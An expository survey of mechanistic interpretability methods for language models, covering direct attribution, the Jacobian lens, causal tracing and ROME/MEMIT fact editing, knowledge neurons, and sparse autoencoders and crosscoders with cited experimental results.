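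| Token | Direct path | Attention path | MLP path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Mrs | 5 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| ely | 0 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| ATION | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

"E" ranks second on every path but has the highest total by 5 points, so softmax gives it about 98% of the probability among these four tokens. Someone who examined only the attention path would conclude that the model would produce "ely". Removing one path would not reveal a single source either, because "E" would still have the highest total without any one of them if the other scores stayed the same.

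In the real model, the other scores would not all stay the same, because the MLP's input includes attention's output. Part of the MLP's score for "E" may depend on information that attention fetched from "ACETYLCHOL", but the sum counts the whole score as the MLP's, because a component's direct contribution excludes its effects through later components.

Even a large direct contribution may not help predict the next token. The largest weight from the token "IN" to any output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The likely cause is that the state has only 256 numbers for 4,096 tokens, so their unembedding vectors overlap, and raising the score of one token also raises the scores of others. Turner and colleagues call such useless or harmful connections interference weights. This one does little damage because the other paths outweigh it.

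To separate these connections from useful ones, they estimated how much each one changes the output probabilities. For a connection that adds a to one token's logit, the estimate is the average over the training text of

½ × p × (1 − p) × a²

where p is the token's probability. The same addition has 2,500 times as much effect on a token with a probability of 0.5 as on one with a probability of 0.0001. By this measure, "utions" fell about three orders of magnitude below the most important connections from "IN", and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". A list of a component's largest direct contributions should therefore come with some check on whether those tokens ever had a realistic chance.

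### The J-lens

The logit lens treats the updates of later layers as zero, and direct attribution ignores how those updates depend on earlier ones. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in the same 2026 paper, includes an approximation of what later layers do. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes when one number in the state after layer l changes. The J-lens averages these tables and multiplies the state by the result:

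J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t

J-lens guess_l = softmax(W_U × norm(J_l h_l))

The average covers 1,000 passages, token positions t, and every position t′ at or after t. If J_l left the state unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens estimates which words a state makes the model more likely to produce, whether next or later.

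Averaging over many passages matters because a representation's effect depends on the context. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the representation of a spider may raise the score of "eight", and in a story it may raise the score of "web". The average keeps mainly what these contexts share, which is presumably the tendency to say "spider". Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of models, has an example in which someone asks a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The top entry in the J-lens is "spiders", which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

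In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it was writing "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". It showed "edly", the rest of the word, only in the last few layers. The middle layers were evidently doing more than improving a guess at the next token. The sequence looks like a calculation in steps, with a later layer using an earlier one's result.

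The tuned lens tends to miss intermediate steps because it is trained only to match the model's final output. One question required the model to think of Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars", but it gave meaningless fragments before 58% of the depth.

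Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known hidden concept. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On questions with several steps, removing the J-lens's direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. However, the tuned lens was best at matching the model's next-token predictions, and the J-lens was worst. These lenses measure different things, so no single lens gives the correct reading of a layer.

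The J-lens has limits too. It covers only concepts that a single token can name. Barez and colleagues note that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings are informative only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Even in that range, the words it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's state, so it misses most of what the layer represents.

Its average may also differ from what happens in any one context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the J-lens registers a direction is a product of three factors:

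strength = average size of the effect × consistency across later tokens × consistency across contexts

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a direction raises a token's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average size of its effect is 1, but its consistency across contexts is 0, so the J-lens does not detect it. The J-lens could therefore miss important computation that is specific to one kind of context.

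One attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 failed. In the small version (124 million parameters), the J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. In the medium version (355 million), the two lenses tied at one layer, and the J-lens ranked the token lower at the other 22. Fitting the J-lens to 150 passages instead of 30 made almost no difference.

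The J-lens also did worst at matching the next token in the original paper, so this part of the result does not contradict it. The J-lens's loss on tokens one to five places further ahead is more surprising, since its average includes effects on later positions. But the test did not look for hidden intermediate concepts, where the J-lens did best in Claude. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model about 75 times the size of GPT-2 medium. Size may explain the different outcomes, though the plain logit lens also already works fairly well on the GPT-2 family.

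## Looking for the layer that stores a fact

A lens can show when an answer becomes readable in a language model, but not which weights supplied it. In 2022, researchers argued that the MLPs of the middle layers contain the decisive weights for facts about the world, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They changed individual facts in a model by editing the weights of just one of those MLPs. Their work is probably the best-known argument that one place in a language model matters more than the rest.

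### Tracing one sentence

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. One example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

1. Run the model normally and save the state at every token after every layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, the Space Needle. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
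3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the state saved from the normal run. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns, then do the same for every other token and layer.

The effect of a state is therefore

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, the noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a state helped most in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there, and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring only the layer 15 state at that subject token brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss.

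Because the state is a running sum, this peak doesn't show what layer 15 itself produced, so Meng and colleagues also restored only the outputs of MLPs or of attention. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once to get these figures, because restoring a single layer's MLP output generally had a negligible effect. They took this as a sign that the decisive information accumulates across layers.

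"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that each middle MLP recognises the subject and adds some of its properties to the running sum, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. The original claim was therefore about MLPs in a range of layers, not one special layer. Some facts did not fit even that pattern. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not the last token of the name.

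### Rewriting one layer

To test their account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by editing one MLP. ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. The pattern of neurons that a subject activates is a key, k, and the vector that the MLP then adds to the state is the value, Wk.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the landmark's key, k\*. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible. Finally, it updates the weights:

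new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*

The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the edit changes the MLP's output by (v\* − Wk\*) times the ratio uᵀk / uᵀk\*. If that ratio is 0 for another Seattle landmark's key, the output for that landmark doesn't change. If it is 0.1, the output changes by a tenth as much as it does for k\*.

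Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false statements into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts, but for similar subjects the true answer was more probable only 40.4% of the time. ROME worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, as the average traces had suggested.

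### Does the traced layer predict the best edit?

An agreement between averages does not show that tracing a particular fact finds the best layer for editing that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Many of the facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edited. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit there:

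rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

P is the probability of the new answer. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been clearly positive if tracing found the right layer to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

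The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the others, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other tested layer. That left little variance for tracing to explain. On rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, but tracing still added just 2.4 points. Tracing was also of little use for facts with traces concentrated in a few layers, and for erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it.

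Restoring a state tests where a run already carries enough information to recover the answer, whereas changing a weight tests whether a layer can add something that overrides what the other layers supply. Suppose five layers each add 1 to Seattle's lead over Paris. An edit that makes a sixth layer add 10 in favour of Paris will change the answer to Paris, even though that layer contributed nothing to the original answer. Later layers may also react to the change, as they do when a layer is missing. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so.

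Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried editing each fact at every layer of three models, using a more stable version of ROME. In each model, a single fixed layer usually worked almost as well as each fact's own best layer. For GPT-2 XL on Meng's dataset, the success rate was 98.7% with the fixed layer and 100% with each fact's best layer. On a dataset of biographies, the rates were 82.6% and 89.0%, compared with 68.9% for the layer chosen by causal tracing. Some layers are therefore much better places to intervene than others, but which layers these are seems to depend more on the model than on where the model stores a particular fact.

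Tracing may not give one location per fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used three differently worded prompts to trace GPT-2 XL's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, and the peak moved from layer 12 to 16 to 20. They also used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. According to the logit lens, "South", from "South Africa", became the top guess only at layer 42 before the edit, whereas "Germany" did so at layer 24 after it. These are single examples, but the second suggests that the edit added a shortcut rather than replacing the original memory.

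### Thousands of edits across several layers

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) extended ROME to many facts at once. Its method, MEMIT, edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. For each fact, it finds the change in the state after layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change and recomputes the states. Next it edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on through layer 8. If every edit works exactly, each layer supplies an equal share.

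The table compares the methods after 10,000 edits to GPT-J. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the reverse held for similar subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
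| ROME, one layer | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT, six layers | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME and MEMIT differ in more than the number of layers they edit. ROME made its 10,000 edits one after another, a method that had worked well for up to about ten edits, while MEMIT made all of its edits together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME forces each new key to produce exactly the required value, while MEMIT only minimises the total error. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) removed one of these differences by making MEMIT's edits one at a time too. Even then, MEMIT forgot only just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME, although its new edits succeeded somewhat less often.

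The cleanest comparison comes from MEMIT's own experiments, where editing more layers improved all three scores and editing late layers was considerably worse. Spreading the edits therefore helps, but only within the right region. The fine-tuning result also shows that one layer can hold 10,000 new answers, though adding them did serious damage to other facts and to the model's fluency. These results don't establish that ordinary training spreads facts the way MEMIT does.

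### Four neurons for a fact

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had made a much more local claim, that a few MLP neurons in BERT express a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". To find these neurons, they raised each neuron's activation gradually from 0 to its normal value and added up its effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly for most wordings of the same fact, an average of 4.13 per fact, mostly in the top layers.

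Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Rewriting the neurons' output weights to change a fact made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons.

The number four depends partly on the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average for each type of fact was between two and five. The selection also nearly guarantees the drop after switching the neurons off, since a single neuron's score equals the amount by which switching it off lowers the probability of the answer. New sentences found on the web provide better evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 for sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer (which the researchers had masked), and 0.019 for sentences collected for the subject alone.

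Dai and colleagues' evidence that facts are stored in the top layers conflicts less than it seems to with Meng and colleagues' evidence for the middle layers. Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so they could not have found a storage site at the subject's name.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, Niu, Liu and colleagues found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun and merely occurs more often with plurals. Editing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. The paper cites success rates of 1.66% to 47.86% for knowledge-neuron edits to facts, across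 two models and two datasets.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, not knowledge. This disagreement is partly about what counts as knowledge. Their results support the idea that a few neurons can have a specific, measurable influence, but they are strong evidence that those neurons don't determine the answer.

### Questions one step away

If an edit changed a fact wherever the model used it, related answers should change too. After Niu and colleagues used ROME to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that the two directions of a fact need separate edits.

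RippleEdits, a collection of tests, measures such failures more systematically. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits with MEMIT and two later methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of question, with an example based on the Prince edit.

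| Question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson (his full name)? | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who is Prince's mother (which should not change)? | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

Depth in the network may explain the zeros. These methods attach the new fact to a key that the subject's name produces in certain layers. If the question doesn't name Prince, the model must first identify the label's founder, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layers. Tracing a two-step fact feature by feature examines this more directly. The other scores may be too high, because a model could get some questions right by copying. *PropMEND* (2025) found that in 31.9% of the collection's questions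 about related facts, the answer appears word for word in the edit.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a method that beat the best earlier one by 9.4% on questions that combine two to four facts. But the method also received the other facts that needed changing in each question's chain of facts, so the gain does not show that a single edit spreads by itself. Edits that work on the edited prompt can also work less well when users ask natural questions or the model answers freely, according to a 2025 benchmark cited in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

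Occasionally, a single edit ruins the model. When Benz and colleagues used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's location for China to Antarctica, the model's perplexity rose fiftyfold. The subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, which is a known trigger for this failure. In such cases, the denominator uᵀk\* in ROME's formula is very small, so the change to the weights is very large.

### How local is a fact?

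*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts as stored in a "distributed but partially localizable form", which fits the evidence well. Facts localise best to the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same site in models that fill in masked words and can read a sentence in both directions, so the site is not specific to GPT-style models.

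The exact layers vary, and even the narrowest peaks span several layers. *Moir* (2026) traced facts to layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and found the most concentrated effects in Qwen3-8B, where they still covered layers 8 to 17. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one rule can trace to different layers depending on how it is expressed. Formulas and verbal descriptions traced to roughly layers 2 to 5, and particular instances traced to layers 12 to 15, so the researchers edited both groups of layers.

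This supports looking for a fact in a band of layers, but not expecting one layer to hold every form of the fact or control everything that follows from it. Nearly all the evidence also concerns simple facts that link a subject to an answer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers chose such facts largely because they are easy to edit and score, so it is unclear whether other kinds of learning are equally local.

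## Crosscoders: one set of features for many layers

If a fact is stored across a band of layers, the features that represent it may span several layers too. The sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of the most common tools for finding features, covers only a single layer. Researchers have therefore tried to learn one set of features for many layers at once, though it is unclear to what extent the learned features span layers.

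### A separate dictionary for every layer

A state of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than this by letting their directions overlap. An SAE tries to recover those directions. It converts the state h into a much longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

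z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction in the layer's state. If only latents 7 and 912 are active, with values of 2 and 0.5, the rebuilt state is 2 × column 7 + 0.5 × column 912 + b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

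The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty grows with the number or size of the active latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

Researchers infer what a latent represents from the text that activates it most strongly, but latents may not match the network's own features. Researchers choose how many latents to train, so an SAE with 30 million latents would not show that a model has 30 million features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats this warning from an earlier release of SAEs.

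Training a separate SAE for each layer of a deep network causes two further problems. One is duplication, because a feature can stay in the running sum for many layers, and the SAE at each of those layers has to learn it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features are present at five consecutive layers, and MLPs partway through combine them into a third feature, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would need 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe these three features. In a diagram of how the latents influence one another, most of the arrows would run from a feature to its copy one layer up.

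Duplicates also turn up in practice. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tried to build dictionaries for several layers of the Gemma 3 language models by joining single-layer SAEs. The joined dictionaries contained latents from different layers that represented more or less the same concept.

The other problem is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers build one feature jointly. Neighbouring MLPs read almost the same running sum, so they can work nearly in parallel, and a network can split the computation of a feature between them. Suppose the MLP in layer 8 adds 0.5 of a feature's direction and the MLP in layer 9 adds another 0.5. The feature would appear at only half strength in the output of either MLP, so an SAE trained on that output could miss it. The feature would appear at full strength in the state after layer 9, but an SAE trained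 on that state would not show that two layers had built it.

### The same directions at every layer

The simplest remedy for duplication is to train a single SAE on the states from all the layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) did this for eight language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.2 3B. They treated the state after each layer as a separate training example, so each latent had one direction for the whole network and they could follow its activation from layer to layer. Because the running sum preserves what earlier layers added, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on.

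A latent usually did not stay active from layer to layer. For any one token, it was often active at just one layer, but that layer differed between tokens. Lawson and colleagues measured this with the variance of the layer number, weighted by the latent's activation. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 5 for one token and, equally strongly, only at layer 15 for another. The variance is 0 for each token alone and 25 for the two together. Over 10 million tokens, a latent's variance for a single token averaged only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. Its variance over all tokens was in turn 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents combined, so most latents did not specialise in a narrow range of layers.

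The researchers also applied the tuned lens's correction to each state before passing it to the SAE, to allow for directions that drift with depth. Single-token variance then made up a larger share of the latent's total variance, but the pattern stayed much the same. The SAE's design could be another cause, because it kept only the 32 largest latents at each layer, so a feature that was still present could drop out when others grew. The result is therefore weak evidence that the features themselves disappear after one layer.

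Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the states of all the layers into one long list and encoding them together, but abandoned this. The method gives each latent only one activation per token, so it can't show how the activation changes with depth. They also doubted that encoding the layers jointly made sense, since attention can greatly change the information at a token's position between early and late layers.

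### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless chose joint encoding. Their crosscoder has a separate set of encoder weights for each layer and adds up the results to get one shared list of latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc,1 h_1 + W_enc,2 h_2 + ... + W_enc,L h_L + b_enc)

A separate decoder then rebuilds each layer's state from the same list:

ĥ_l = W_dec,l z + b_dec,l

A crosscoder latent has one activation for each token but a different direction at every layer. It counts as the same feature at two layers if it helps to rebuild both on the same inputs, even if its direction has changed, whereas in the multi-layer SAE its direction must be the same.

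The loss adds up the errors of all the layers and a penalty for each active latent:

loss = sum over l of ‖h_l − ĥ_l‖² + sum over i of z_i × (‖d_i,1‖ + ... + ‖d_i,L‖)

Here d_i,l is latent i's direction at layer l, including its length. If a latent has an activation of 2 and its directions at three layers have lengths of 1, 1 and 0.5, its penalty is 2 × 2.5 = 5. Writing to another layer always adds to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error there by more than the added penalty. Summing the lengths also makes the loss comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs.

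The version above is acausal because a latent can use the state after layer 18 to help describe the state after layer 2, which the model computed earlier. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and later ones. Strictly causal versions include cross-layer transcoders, which predict MLP outputs and are useful for tracing predictions.

### Fewer latents, more computation

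Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It could represent a feature with one latent where the SAEs needed several copies, which left more latents for other features.

The crosscoder needed fewer latents than the SAEs, but this did not reduce computation. Each crosscoder latent has weights for all 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes about as much computation to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each (180,000 in total). At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

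When each latent was limited to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss changed roughly linearly as the window widened from one layer to all 18, so no particular width offered a notably better trade-off. This suggests that features have no typical span. Weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many latents as acausal ones to perform equally well, although they used computation slightly more efficiently.

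Computing demands also limited the crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues released for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The crosscoders were weakly causal and covered only four layers of each model, from about 25% to 85% of its depth. To save time, the researchers started training from single-layer SAEs. After training, the latents' directions were still fairly similar to their starting points, which the researchers took as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations of crosscoder features. This gives some support to the one-layer view, although the starting point may have influenced the final directions.

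### Features that grow, fade and turn

The length of a latent's direction at each layer indicates how strongly the latent appears there. For most latents in the 18-layer model, the length peaked at one layer and fell off on either side, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many latents had considerable length at most or even all layers. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted substantially. Barez and colleagues especially value crosscoders' ability to separate features that persist unchanged from features that later layers modify.

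A feature's gradual growth across layers fits cross-layer superposition, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also produce the feature fully and the next amplify it. They think telling the two cases apart would probably require tracing the computation. They describe their whole report as preliminary.

One of their experiments came closer to measuring what a layer produces. They trained a crosscoder on the state before an MLP and the MLP's output, but the encoder read only the state. The latents formed three clear groups, appearing only in the state, only in the output, or in both. The output-only latents may be features that the MLP computed. One of them responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and received input from latents for particular words of this kind.

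Many latents that appeared both before and after the MLP had a different direction in each place. MLPs may therefore change only the direction of some features, which would help explain the drift.

### Eight layers on paper, two in use

The length of a latent's direction at a layer describes what the latent writes there, but not which layers activate it. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately, using crosscoders with 16,384 latents for eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

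Their first measure uses the length N_l of a latent's direction at each layer:

norm coherence = (N_1 + N_2 + ... + N_L) / (largest N_l)

For the second, they replaced one layer's state with zeros in the crosscoder's input and recorded the average relative change in the latent's activation, S_l:

functional coherence = (S_1 + S_2 + ... + S_L) / (largest S_l)

Both measures run from 1, when one layer accounts for everything, to L, when all the layers count equally. Suppose a latent's directions have the same length at all eight layers, so its norm coherence is 8. If zeroing one layer removes all of the latent's activation, zeroing another removes 60%, and zeroing any of the other six removes 7%, its functional coherence is 1 + 0.6 + 6 × 0.07 = 2.02.

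The ordinary crosscoders resembled this example, with an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that a typical latent takes its information from only one or two layers. The figure of 2 could also mean that a latent depends mainly on one layer and weakly on the other seven, since 1 + 7 × 0.14 is about 2. Under either reading, the dependence is far from even.

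This is strong evidence that the lengths alone are not enough to show that a latent draws on many layers, but weaker evidence that the crosscoder has failed. A latent in a weakly causal crosscoder reads from one layer by design, so its functional coherence is 1, yet it can correctly describe a feature that persists through all later layers. If neighbouring states contain nearly the same information, one of them may be enough to detect the feature. The low score is a more serious problem for features that several layers build jointly, because a latent that reads only one layer may miss what the others contribute.

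### Two causes and two remedies

Demou and colleagues blame two aspects of the standard design. First, each layer has its own encoder and decoder weights, and the reconstruction loss is a sum of separate errors for each layer, so nothing encourages a latent to stand for the same thing at, say, layers 8 and 15. Second, the loss does not penalise a latent for depending on a single layer.

Their remedy for the first problem is to make the layers share weights. They stack the encoder's weights into a three-dimensional table, with one entry for each combination of state dimension j, latent i and layer l, and build the table from smaller ones. In the simpler of the two versions they tested, each entry is

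E(j, i, l) = sum over r of W(j, r) × U(i, r) × V(l, r)

Each value of r stands for a shared pattern. W gives its direction in the state, V gives its strength at each layer, and U gives the amount of it in each latent. Changing U for one latent therefore changes its weights at several layers at once. The decoder has the same form. The main experiments used a more flexible version, in which the effect of a layer can vary more between latents. In both versions, the researchers set the number of patterns so that the total number of weights matched the ordinary crosscoder's, so any improvement did not come from extra weights.

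Random masking addresses the second problem. During training, each layer's state had a 5% chance of being replaced by zeros for each token, but the crosscoder still had to rebuild the original states of all eight layers. At least one layer was missing on about a third of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%). A latent that reads from several layers can still respond when one of them is missing, but a latent that depends on that layer alone can't.

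Functional coherence stayed at about 2 with either weight sharing or masking alone, and roughly doubled with both. Demou and colleagues explain that, without shared weights, masking adjusts only the layers a latent already uses and does not extend the latent to new ones.

### Results on four models

The researchers tested the latents as probes on six classification tasks, including identifying the topics of news articles and the sentiment of product reviews. For each task, they picked the single latent that best separated the classes and scored it on new examples. The table shows the average F1 scores in percent.

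| Model | Per-layer SAE | Ordinary crosscoder | Shared weights | Shared weights and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Ordinary crosscoders scored 13 to 18 points below per-layer SAEs on the three larger models. They were slightly ahead on GPT-2 Small, mostly because of one task that used proceedings of the European Parliament, and they trailed on four of the other five tasks. Crosscoders with shared weights scored higher than per-layer SAEs on every model.

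Sharing weights also reduced the crosscoder's squared reconstruction error, by roughly 30% to 50%. The ordinary crosscoder had a larger error than the SAEs on all four models, and about twice as large on Gemma 2 2B (3.29 against 1.58). With shared weights, the crosscoder's error was well below the SAEs' on GPT-2 Small, about equal on the Pythia models and still higher on Gemma (2.03).

Demou and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini judge, from each latent's strongest examples, whether the latent represented a meaningful concept or a surface pattern, such as a type of punctuation. With shared weights and masking, the number of meaningful latents rose from 160 to 2,045 on GPT-2 Small and from 405 to 3,319 on Gemma 2 2B. The smallest increase was threefold, on Pythia-1.4B. Latents for surface patterns also became more common on three of the four models, so part of the gain came from having more latents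 that fitted either description.

The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at this distinction. They also trained each version only once per model and covered only eight layers, so the results may not hold for a crosscoder that spans a whole network.

### Does masking find features that span layers?

Masking could reveal features that really span layers, or it could simply reward the crosscoder for spreading its latents across layers. Suppose a feature is equally easy to read from all eight layers, and the latent's normal activation is 1. A latent that reads only one layer loses its whole activation when that layer is masked, which happens 5% of the time, so its expected squared error is 0.05 × 1² = 0.05. A latent that takes an eighth of its activation from each layer has an expected squared error of only about 0.008. Training therefore strongly favours the second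 latent, although both describe the same feature in the same network.

The reward works only if other layers contain the information a latent needs. Masking barely increased the reconstruction error (from 2.03 to 2.07 on Gemma). Even with masking, some latents kept a functional coherence of 1.0, including one for digits and one for closing brackets. Others reached about 7, including one for US states and cities and one for words expressing negative emotions. Demou and colleagues chose these examples from the extremes, but the examples suggest that a latent with high coherence can correspond to a meaningful concept.

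However, what one layer writes normally stays in the running sum, so high functional coherence suggests that a feature is present at several layers, not that several layers produced it. Testing whether they produced it jointly would require measuring removal effects in the language model itself. Demou and colleagues zeroed states only in the crosscoder's input, after the language model had finished running.

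The probing scores are also evidence against treating wider spread as better, because no setting gave both the best score and the highest functional coherence. The best scores came from shared weights without masking, where functional coherence was still about 2. Adding masking lowered the average score by 5 to 9 points. In further tests on Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose steadily as the chance of masking increased from 0 to 10%, but cutting the number of weights to an eighth hardly affected it.

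The researcher therefore partly chooses how many layers a latent depends on. The count of meaningful latents doesn't show whether masking improves them, because the comparison was between the ordinary crosscoder and a version with both masking and shared weights. The evidence so far is clearer for sharing weights than for masking. Masking seems mainly to make latents detect features that several layers already contain, which may be useful for finding persistent features but doesn't establish cross-layer superposition.

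### Between one state and the next

A crosscoder's latents, even if accurate, don't show how the network computes one feature from others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies this question in a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories. It uses an acausal crosscoder with 1,536 latents to reconstruct activations at 17 points, before and after attention and the MLPs.

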